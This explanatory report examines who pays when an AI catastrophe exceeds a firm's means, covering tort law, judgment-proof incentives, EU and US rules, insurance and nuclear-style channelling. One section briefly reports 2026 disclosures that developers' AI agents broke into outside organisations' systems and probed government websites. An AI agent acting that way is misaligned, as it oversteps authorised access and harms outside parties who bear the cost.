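# Who should pay for an AI catastrophe that exceeds what the responsible company can pay

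## What is residual catastrophic liability, and why does it matter who bears it?

Residual liability is the part of a loss that stays unpaid once the responsible firm's insurance and assets have run out. It matters most for catastrophes, because an ordinary accident rarely costs more than a sizeable company and its insurers can pay. In AI, the main concern is foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and many other products. A fault in one, or a criminal's use of it, could cause harm in many places at once. Friedman (2025) argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that no single AI firm could cover a large enough catastrophe, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

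No AI accident has come anywhere near that size. Legislators still have a reason to decide in advance who would pay, because that decision affects how careful companies are as well as who bears the loss.

### The parties

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a foundation model and sells access to it. A software company, the deployer, builds the model into a system that controls chemical dosing at waterworks. The model runs on a cloud company's servers. An operator at one of the waterworks, the end user, gives the system a routine instruction, but the system badly mishandles it and a toxic discharge goes into the river. People in a town downstream fall ill. They are bystanders who have no contract with the waterworks or any of the companies involved, and most of them have never heard of the model.

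Real chains include more companies than this. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists others that tort law might also reach, including fine-tuners (who adapt a finished model to a particular task), makers of tools for AI agents, internet intermediaries and chip manufacturers.

Bystanders are the hard case because they have no contract with the firm. A customer can demand a warranty, pay less for a risky product or go elsewhere, so the seller has a commercial reason to make the product safe. The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that when the people at risk are a firm's own customers, rules that force the firm to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable, because buyers who know the danger already weigh it when they decide whether to buy. Residents of a town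 downstream do not make that decision, and no price in the supply chain reflects their injuries, which are third-party harm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds a similar split in AI. Developers spend heavily to stop chatbots from inventing facts because these errors lose them business. Protection against a rare disaster wins few customers, and Trout thinks developers neglect it.

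### The legal terms

A bystander who wants compensation from any of these companies sues in tort, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts. Until the United States has firmer regulation, tort law is largely what governs how foundation models are made and released, according to Ramakrishnan in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

Most tort claims rest on negligence, which means the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply a form of strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are reluctant to lengthen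 the list. A legislature could instead impose strict liability by statute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by classing their work as ultra-hazardous.

Often more than one company is to blame. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor, considers a model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third deploys, and says the victim could potentially sue all three. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole judgment from whichever company she chooses, but no more than her full loss in total. The company that paid then has recourse, a right to recover the other companies' shares from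 them. Some American states instead hold each defendant liable only for its own share of the fault.

When one responsible party is bankrupt, the choice between those rules determines who bears its share of the loss. Suppose the river accident costs $100 million, a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the deployer 30%, and the developer has no money. Under joint and several liability, the townspeople collect all $100 million from the deployer, whose $70 million claim against the developer is worthless. Under the share-by-share rule, they collect only the deployer's $30 million and bear the other $70 million themselves.

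### How a loss gets paid

The first source of compensation is liability insurance, which by some estimates that Trout cites supplies 90% of all the money that tort victims receive. But every policy has a ceiling, and most exclude some kinds of loss. Weil told AXRP that the ceiling for the largest policies is around $10 billion. Reti and Weil (2026) say in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI.

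The firm's own assets come next. These may be worth much less after a disaster, because much of a young AI company's value lies in its software, its reputation and its staff's know-how, and staff can leave. Lenders with security over the firm's property are also usually paid before accident victims.

Whatever is left after that is the residual, and by default it stays with the people who were harmed. An injured person without insurance bears the loss herself. If she has health or property insurance, her insurer takes on part of the loss and spreads it across its other customers. Governments may add relief money, which taxpayers fund. The findings in Tsalidis's bill describe losses from catastrophic AI harm that are too large for any individual victim or deployer to absorb or insure.

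Weil uses the phrase "practically non-compensable" for harms that no lawsuit could make good. These include human extinction, any collapse in which courts stop working, and losses that are merely too big to collect, such as a million deaths. The idea of residual liability applies only to the last kind, because only then do victims and courts survive to argue over the unpaid part.

### Catastrophic does not mean residual

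Recent American statutes on frontier AI set the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly 50 to 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. These two measures are roughly equivalent. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to Weil's interviewer on AXRP, so a hundred deaths come to $1 billion (Weil notes that tort awards are somewhat lower). The largest developers could pay for damage of this size in full. Trout judged from mid-2025 finances that the biggest technology companies could bear even a $20 billion loss, but many start-ups could not.

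An accident that no statute would call a catastrophe can also leave a residual. If a start-up with $5 million in the bank and no insurance causes $20 million of harm, the residual is $15 million. Whether there is a residual depends on the size of the loss compared with the means of whoever has to pay. At the regulators' figure, Weil's million deaths would come to $10 trillion, which is more than anyone could pay.

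### Why a firm that cannot pay takes less care

The residual is a problem for victims, and it also changes what the firm does before any accident. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages that a court might order. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000, because he can only lose what he has.

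An example with invented numbers shows the effect, though nobody knows the true numbers for an AI system. In this example, a firm that spends x billion dollars on care faces a yearly chance of disaster of 0.02/(1 + x). With no care, the chance is 2%. The first $1 billion halves it to 1%, but halving it again takes another $2 billion, so each extra dollar reduces the chance by less. The disaster would cost $800 billion, and the firm has $200 billion.

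Imagine for a moment that the firm could pay for everything. Its expected cost is what it spends on care plus the chance of disaster times the harm:

x + 800 × 0.02/(1 + x) = x + 16/(1 + x)

Spending another dollar on care is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. Differentiating the second term shows that each extra dollar reduces expected harm by 16/(1 + x)² dollars. Setting this equal to 1 gives (1 + x)² = 16, so x = 3. The firm spends $3 billion and leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster. Expected harm is 0.5% of $800 billion, or $4 billion, which brings the total to its minimum of $7 billion.

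Now put the real limit back. The firm can lose only $200 billion, so the sum it minimises is

x + 200 × 0.02/(1 + x) = x + 4/(1 + x)

and the same step gives (1 + x)² = 4, so x = 1. It spends $1 billion and leaves a 1% chance. Its own expected bill is $3 billion, made up of $1 billion for care and $2 billion in expected payments to victims. But expected harm is now 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, which brings the true total to $9 billion. The firm pays $2 billion of that $8 billion. The other $6 billion of expected loss goes unpaid.

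Spending the extra $2 billion on care would cut the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, which would reduce expected harm to the world by $4 billion. But it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $1 billion, half a percent of the $200 billion it would lose in a disaster, so the firm has a financial reason not to spend the money.

Repeating the calculation for firms of different wealth gives this (all money in billions of dollars):

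| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost | Expected loss unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 16 | 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 1% | 9 | 6 |
| 450 | 2 | 0.67% | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 800 | 3 | 0.5% | 7 | 0 |

The top row matches Shavell's general proof that a firm under strict liability takes no care when its assets are below a certain level.

Besides deciding how much care to take, the firm must decide whether to release the product at all. It will do so if the product earns more than the $3 billion that the firm expects to bear. A product worth $5 billion therefore goes to market even though its expected total cost is $9 billion, which leaves the world $4 billion worse off on average.

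Shavell found that the loss of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose courts treat $3 billion of spending as reasonable care. A firm that spends this much owes no damages, so its total cost is $3 billion. If it spends less, its best choice is $1 billion, and its total cost, as above, is also $3 billion. With these numbers the firm is indifferent between the two, but a firm with slightly more than $200 billion would choose to spend the $3 billion. Under strict liability, that same firm would still spend about $1 billion.

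But under negligence, the victims of a disaster at a careful firm get nothing from it, whereas strict liability would have got them a quarter of their loss. The expected unpaid loss still falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, because the disaster is half as likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we consider everyone at risk or only the people the disaster hits.

Insurance makes the same conflict sharper. The firm in the example would not choose to buy any, because three-quarters of the premium for full cover would go towards losses it would never otherwise bear. Suppose the government compels it to insure the full $800 billion (setting aside that nobody sells such a policy). If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, it charges $4 billion if the firm spends $3 billion on care and more if it spends less, so the firm chooses to spend the $3 billion. If the insurer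 cannot observe care, the premium does not depend on it, and the firm has no reason to spend anything on care. Victims would then be fully compensated, but the chance of disaster would rise to 2%, twice what it was when the firm had no insurance, and the fair premium would rise to $16 billion.

Shavell's model is much simpler than the situation real companies face. It assumes that the harm has one known size and that care changes its likelihood but not its scale. Courts always identify the responsible firm and award the full loss, and the firm cares only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. The model also assumes that spending on care does not reduce the assets victims could later claim. This last assumption hardly matters, because if the money does come out of the firm's $200 billion, the firm's spending on care rises only from $1 billion to $1.005 billion.

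Trout stresses a more serious gap: the firm in the model cares only about the assets it holds today. Real companies have future profits to protect, and their leaders have motives other than money. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash ready for an accident. He expects the race for market share and overconfidence to distort safety decisions at least as much. This concession is notable because Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and insurance is a standard remedy for judgment-proof firms.

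Outside AI, however, Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, and that compulsory insurance can help. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly certain, but we can only guess at its size for an AI developer.

### Three families of answer

Proposals for dealing with the residual fall into three groups. Channelling directs every claim for a type of accident to one party, so that victims know whom to sue and that party knows it must be ready to pay. Pools spread the excess across the whole industry, while indemnities, in which a government promises to cover another party's liability, spread it across taxpayers. Compensation schemes pay victims from a fund through an administrative claim instead of a lawsuit.

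Pooling proposals already exist for AI. Friedman would make frontier firms jointly bear damages beyond what the responsible firm can pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government indemnify developers and charge each a compulsory fee that rises with the risk it creates. Strict liability alone belongs to none of the families, because it makes a judgment easier to win but gives the firm no more money to pay it.

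People judge these arrangements by four aims: deterrence, compensation, innovation that companies can afford, and fairness. As the insurance example showed, deterrence and compensation can conflict. Courts are also a wasteful way to compensate victims. Shavell cites a survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and the rest went to lawyers and others.

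The simplest remedy for a judgment-proof firm is to ban it from the activity until it holds enough assets, which in the worked example means $800 billion. A firm with $200 billion would then have to stay out, even though its product is worth $20 billion and costs everyone a total of $9 billion, including the cost of the firm's carelessness. Shavell accordingly finds that the best asset requirement in his model is always smaller than the possible harm.

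Fairness is the hardest of the four to define. Most people would want the company that profits from a risk to pay for any resulting harm. Yet judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The town downstream or taxpayers then bear the rest of the loss, though neither had a say in how much the company spent on precautions.

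## Who would pay today if a foundation model contributed to a catastrophe?

Under the law and contracts in force in late 2026, the victims of a $50 billion catastrophe would probably bear much of the loss themselves, unless they could prove their case against one of the few developers rich enough to pay. How much they recovered would depend on the country, the kind of loss and the developer.

Suppose the chemical-dosing system from the earlier example runs at several hundred waterworks, and a single fault in the foundation model makes it malfunction at many of them in the same week. Deaths and injuries account for $30 billion of the loss, damage to homes and belongings for $10 billion, and business losses for another $10 billion. The business losses include $4 billion in damaged property and $6 billion in trade lost by firms that suffered no physical damage, such as hotels on a river that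 visitors avoid. In a second version, the model has no such fault, but a criminal uses it to help attack the same waterworks.

### Suing in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it would do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law does not focus on liability for harm and limits fines to $1 million. Victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

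To win in negligence, the victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it broke the duty, and that the breach caused their loss. Anyone with a physical injury or damaged property can easily show a duty, because American law recognises a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm. A duty to avoid causing purely financial loss exists only in narrow circumstances. The hotels would therefore probably recover nothing, and $6 billion of the loss would be excluded from the negligence claims even if the developer was careless.

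Carelessness is harder to prove because the company holds the evidence. Published safety practices may help plaintiffs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in American courts, since judges ask what practice would have been reasonable, not only what is common in the industry. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer negligence from a sufficiently bad malfunction, as courts already do with some defective products. He proposes this as a change courts should make, so the waterworks victims could not count on it. He also worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks at all, because a bad test result can later become the plaintiffs' best evidence.

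To prove causation, the victims must also show that the developer's carelessness led to the discharge, not just that the model caused it. If the developer skipped a month of safety tests, for example, they must show that those tests would have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have repaired the model or held it back. Weil thinks this requirement will make it hard to hold developers liable, because nobody can trace a fault through the inner workings of a model.

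Ramakrishnan is more optimistic because courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the act caused it. The victims in the first version of the case would have a fair chance under that rule, though other courts need not apply it as generously.

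In the criminal version, the victims might not even be able to show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, but there may be no record if it has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan notes the perverse result that the riskier way of releasing a model can also make the developer harder to sue.

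The attacker's guilt is another obstacle. Courts sometimes treat a third party's crime as breaking the chain of causation, or rule that the defendant had no duty to prevent it. They have held, for example, that a car dealer need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. But a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made that crime likely. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

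The theft of a dangerous model from a badly guarded server closely resembles the anthrax case. The case of a customer who tricks a publicly available model into helping him falls somewhere between the anthrax and car cases. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should apply only to particular applications, never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing for foreseeable misuse, but he concedes that the extent of their liability is unclear.

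Product liability might be an easier route, because some of its rules don't require proof of carelessness. No state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot built on a large language model was a product. The ruling was preliminary, and no higher court will review it because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

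Even if the waterworks model is a product, its developer can argue that the model was a sound component and that the dosing company built a bad system around it. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a maker of industrial parts in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), partly because it doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the dangers of every product that might contain its parts. That concern is greater for a foundation model because customers can use it for almost anything.

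### Suing in the European Union

European victims will soon have a simpler claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability, so they won't have to prove that the company was at fault. They must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed them. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

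The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software that its author supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software.

In the waterworks case, the dosing company is the manufacturer of the finished product, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the dosing system defective, each is liable to the victims for the whole loss. A company that substantially modifies a product also becomes a manufacturer, so some fine-tuners could count as manufacturers. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The waterworks operator only uses the system, so any claim against it falls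 under national law.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work. It therefore covers the $30 billion of injuries and the $10 billion of damage to homes, but not the $10 billion that businesses lost.

For a very large accident, the new directive's most important change may be that countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million, which in this case would be less than half a percent of the loss from deaths and injuries. Companies cannot limit their liability to victims by contract either.

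Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume the product was defective. They make the same presumption after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or when the product breaks a safety law meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

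The criminal version of the case looks better for the victims in Europe too. The manufacturer of a defective product owes victims the full amount even if a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The dispute would then be over whether weak safeguards against misuse count as a defect. But a developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. Nobody understands much about why models behave as they do, so this defence could defeat many claims, unless a country uses its power to abolish it for certain products.

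A second law would have covered some of the losses outside this directive. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law would have kept each country's negligence rules but made them easier to use against AI companies, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output.

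Without it, businesses seeking compensation for their $10 billion in losses, and anyone who blames the waterworks operator, must rely on ordinary national law, usually that of the country where the damage occurred. Some countries are more generous than others in compensating purely financial loss, so the hotels' chances could depend on which side of a border river they are on.

### What the contracts change

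Developers' contracts mostly determine how companies divide the loss among themselves. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped each side's liability to the other, with some exceptions, at roughly the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms for individual users set the cap at the greater of a year's payments or $100.

These limits do not bind the people downstream, because a contract can take away the rights only of those who agreed to it. The dosing company did agree, so the limits apply to its own claim against the developer. Suppose it pays the developer $2 million a year for access to the model, and the victims collect $200 million from the company. The cap probably limits what the company can then recover from the developer to about $2 million, even if a court thinks the developer was mostly at fault.

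Indemnities can move money in the other direction, from the customer to the developer. OpenAI's business terms have required customers to cover claims that outsiders bring over the customers' applications. If the victims sue the developer first, it can therefore seek reimbursement from the dosing company. That works in a small case, but a $50 billion case would bankrupt the dosing company. It could then reimburse almost nothing, and the developer would still have to pay whatever a court had ordered.

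Developers give customers some indemnities, but these cover copyright risk rather than catastrophes. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to cover business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools, and Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how companies from OpenAI to Adobe made similar offers within months. Unlike customers, members of the public who might be harmed in a catastrophe cannot bargain for such protection.

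### What insurers would pay

The developer's own insurance would contribute little. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.6% of the loss.

The dosing company and the waterworks would have their own insurance policies. Insurers wrote many of these without AI in mind, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude harm caused by AI, which the industry calls silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form, and that insurers have not charged for it. Its lead author works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in persuading others that the old policies are inadequate.

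Silent cover could help the victims, because American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. But Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, which is how an insurer would describe the attack on the waterworks. They also exclude war-like acts, and an insurer would surely cite that exclusion if a foreign government were responsible.

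The limits on these policies are another problem. An insurer usually treats all the lawsuits that arise from one error as a single claim. If the dosing company has a limit of $5 million per claim, it gets at most $5 million, even if thousands of people sue.

Since January 2026, American insurers have also had a standard way to exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies, which most businesses carry in case they injure outsiders. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, published optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. The broader one, CG 40 47, applies to bodily injury and property damage. A narrower one, CG 40 48, removes cover only for injuries such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted its own exclusion. Two waterworks with the same dosing system could now differ in whether they have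 cover, depending on which clauses their insurers added.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged whether each product covered each threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or had no public position on it. The paper finds that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. Munich Re, for example, has insured since 2018 against models that become less accurate as conditions change, while Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. The study relies mainly on insurers' public statements and counts a threat as covered if a marketing page names it, so the paper treats its count of covered threats as an upper limit.

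Leung and colleagues single out the risk in the waterworks case as new. Insurers can normally pay claims out of premiums because most policyholders do not have an accident in the same year, but a fault in a popular foundation model could make hundreds of them claim at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of foundation-model deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

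No single company can buy $50 billion of insurance, though the industry has enough capital to cover a loss that size. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital in the 2023 figures he cites, so a $50 billion loss would use up less than 5% of it.

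Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate, which implies it is not available today. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses resulting from a failure at an upstream model provider. That is sensible for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but it would leave the waterworks without cover for this accident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers who exclude a risk also cannot offer lower premiums to companies that adopt good safety practices against it.

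### What the developer could pay

With so little insurance, compensation depends almost entirely on the developer's own money. If the American victims win on every point except the hotels' lost business, the developer owes $44 billion.

The largest technology companies could pay $44 billion. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and similar amounts in yearly revenue, according to Trout. The payment would hurt any of them but probably not bankrupt it.

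OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge, partly because they have grown quickly. In 2025 Trout counted both among the start-ups that a $20 billion loss might bankrupt. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In August 2026 a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $65 billion.

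Neither figure is money that victims could collect. Revenue has to cover computing power and staff first, and by one estimate OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024. A valuation is an estimate of what a company's future profits are worth, based on what a few investors paid for a small stake in the company. To turn that value into cash after a disaster, the company would have to sell new shares or borrow.

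Whether the company could raise the money depends on how much of its value survives. A company worth $852 billion that owes victims $44 billion could raise that sum by giving investors about 5% of the business, if they still valued it at $852 billion. If the disaster cut its value by 90%, to $85 billion, they would want just over half. If its value fell by about 95%, to less than $44 billion, no investor would put in the money, because even owning the whole company would not repay it.

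A fall of that size would be extraordinary for most companies, but it is easier to imagine at a developer whose products all depend on the same few models. A regulator might order the faulty model off the market, and customers might abandon the others because they no longer trust them. Employees could also leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Shareholders would lose their investment, but the law would not normally make them pay more.

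If the company went bankrupt but its business was still worth running, a court could approve a plan that gives victims shares or a claim on future profits. Secured lenders would still be paid first, and shares in a disgraced AI company would do little to help victims pay hospital bills.

The table gives the result for the American version of the case, in billions of dollars. The finances of the two weaker companies are invented, and the figures leave out lawyers' fees, other creditors' claims and the small sums that the dosing company and the waterworks might contribute.

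| Developer | Paid to victims | Residual liability | Loss with no valid claim | Total left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | 44 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Start-up that collapses, leaving $10 billion | 10 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Small developer with $0.5 billion | 0.5 | 43.5 | 6 | 49.5 |
| Any developer that wins in court | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the bottom row, there is no residual liability because a developer that wins its case owes nothing, but the victims are worse off than in any other row. More insurance or a larger reserve would help victims in the second and third rows, but it wouldn't help those who failed to prove causation or lost because a court ruled that a criminal was solely to blame.

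Even the $6 billion estimate of lost trade may be much too low. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and business slowed. Few people who lost income that way would have a claim against the developer.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of several outside organisations. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. These incidents were far smaller than the waterworks case, but they raise the same question of who pays when the victim is an outsider.

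There seems to be no public record of who paid for the investigations and repairs, or of any lawsuit or settlement over them. The companies may have settled privately. An organisation that suffers a break-in normally pays for its own clean-up unless it recovers the money from its insurer or whoever was responsible, so the victims probably paid at first.

If one of them did sue in the United States, product liability would probably not help. It covers harm from products that a company sells or distributes, and Ramakrishnan argues that it does not cover a model the developer uses only internally. He cites one of these break-ins as proof that internal use can already harm outsiders. The developers' standard terms would not apply either, unless the victim was a customer and the terms were broad enough to cover an event unrelated to its purchases.

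That leaves negligence, where the victims would have some advantages. The developer was running the agents itself, so it could not blame a customer or an outside criminal, and its logs should record what happened. A California law, AB 316, also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

A victim's losses from a break-in are mostly staff time, consultants' fees and lost business, and courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when there is financial loss but no physical damage. The organisation could lose its case for the same reason as the hotels on the river, even with clear evidence of who was responsible and a defendant that could easily afford to pay. In Europe, the new directive would not help it either, because only individuals can claim under it.

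## What does channelling liability to one party achieve, and what does it cost?

The waterworks victims could sue the developer, the dosing company or the waterworks, and each would have reason to blame the other two. Channelling settles that dispute in advance by naming, in a statute or treaty, the one party that must pay, whoever was at fault.

Legislators rarely adopt channelling alone, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the rules around it. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) lists five principles behind the international treaties on nuclear accidents: strict liability, channelling, a liability cap, compulsory insurance and a single court for all claims. Channelling determines who pays but not how much. Germany, Switzerland and Japan all channel claims to the nuclear operator (the company that runs the plant) without capping what it owes.

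### Legal and economic channelling

Suppose a valve in a reactor cracks because its manufacturer skipped a test, and radiation escapes. Two treaties from the early 1960s govern claims for such damage in many countries: the Paris Convention, which covers mainly Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention, which is open to the whole world. Both make the operator exclusively liable, an arrangement called legal channelling. The victims can claim only from the operator and cannot sue the manufacturer, even if they can prove it was careless. Once the operator has paid, it generally cannot recover the money from the manufacturer either, unless their contract expressly allows it or someone meant to cause the damage.

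The United States uses economic channelling instead. Victims could still sue the valve manufacturer under ordinary tort law and win, but the operator's insurance has to cover anyone liable for the accident, so it would pay the manufacturer's damages. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a single law firm represented the plant's operator, designer and builder, according to Faure and Vanden Borre. Such companies would normally hire separate lawyers and blame each other, but these had little reason to because the same insurance covered them all.

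Both versions originated in the United States. *Nuclear Liability* (Abraham) explains that until 1954 the US government or its military ran every nuclear facility in the country, and the government was liable for any accident. Once private companies were allowed to own reactors, victims could have sued any supplier, designer, contractor or manufacturer involved under ordinary law. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US nuclear regulator, says the Act was meant to ensure there was money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment.

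American suppliers also wanted to sell reactors abroad. Faure and Vanden Borre say the treaties adopted legal channelling mainly to shield these suppliers. A 1959 study by Harvard Law School and an industry association had concluded that the easiest way to protect them was to abolish tort claims against them. The United States therefore encouraged other countries to adopt a stricter rule than its own. The usual explanation for the difference is that Congress did not want to override state tort law.

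### What it achieves

The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* presents the industry's argument that having a single defendant makes litigation simpler. Under channelling, victims need only show that the damage came from the plant. Otherwise, even victims who can rely on strict liability would have to work out whose valve, pipe or software failed in a plant they cannot enter.

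Channelling also means that the industry does not have to insure the same accident several times. Suppose insurers are willing to risk $500 million in total on one reactor. If the operator and four suppliers could all be liable for the same accident, the insurers have to assume that all five policies might pay out at once, so they can offer each company only $100 million of cover. If only the operator was to blame, victims then receive $100 million of the $500 million. If claims can go only to the operator, it can buy the full $500 million of cover, which is available to victims whoever was at fault. This was one of the two main reasons the Paris Convention's drafters gave for channelling, along with avoiding complicated lawsuits between companies.

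Channelling also makes suppliers willing to sell. Without it, a company that earns $20,000 on a valve would risk owing billions. It would either refuse the order or add the cost of insurance to its price, and then the operator would pay for the cover anyway.

Faure and Vanden Borre accept that fewer lawsuits mean lower legal costs, but doubt that the saving is worth what legal channelling takes away. They point out that the American system makes a similar saving without abolishing anyone's right to sue.

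### What it costs

A company takes too little care when it bears only part of the harm it causes. This principle explains why judgment-proof firms take too little care, and it is also the starting point for the economic objection to channelling. Jacob and Lovat (2016), who trace the principle to the economist A. C. Pigou, ask how to apply it when several companies contribute to one accident, since there is only one bill to divide. If two companies each expect to pay half, each has only half the incentive it should have to take care. Channelling gives one company the full incentive, but the others then have no incentive from liability.

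Preventing victims from suing the manufacturer would matter little if the operator could pass on the incentive for safety by contract. Suppose a better valve costs an extra $1 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand, which reduces expected harm by $10 million. An operator that would have to pay for the whole accident, and could afford to, would spend the extra $1 million. The manufacturer would then make the better valve because its customer wants it.

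If the law caps the operator's liability at $500 million, the better valve saves the operator only $500,000, so it buys the cheaper one. A wealthy manufacturer liable for the other $9.5 billion would have fitted the better valve without being asked, but channelling has removed that liability. The cap and the channelling rule together do more harm than either would alone. According to Faure and Vanden Borre, Trebilcock and Winter's *The economics of nuclear accident law* (1997) is among the economic works that criticise the international treaties for failing to expose those who create nuclear risks to the full cost.

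Contracts have other limits. The operator has to be able to tell a good valve from a bad one. It can ask the manufacturer to promise to share the cost of an accident, but a small manufacturer's promise is worth no more than its assets. A contract can also move a channelled loss only between parties who deal with each other. The operator can bargain with the valve manufacturer, which can bargain with its steel supplier. But the people living near the plant cannot bargain with any of them, and the operator cannot bargain with a stranger whose carelessness might damage the plant, such as the pilot of a passing aircraft.

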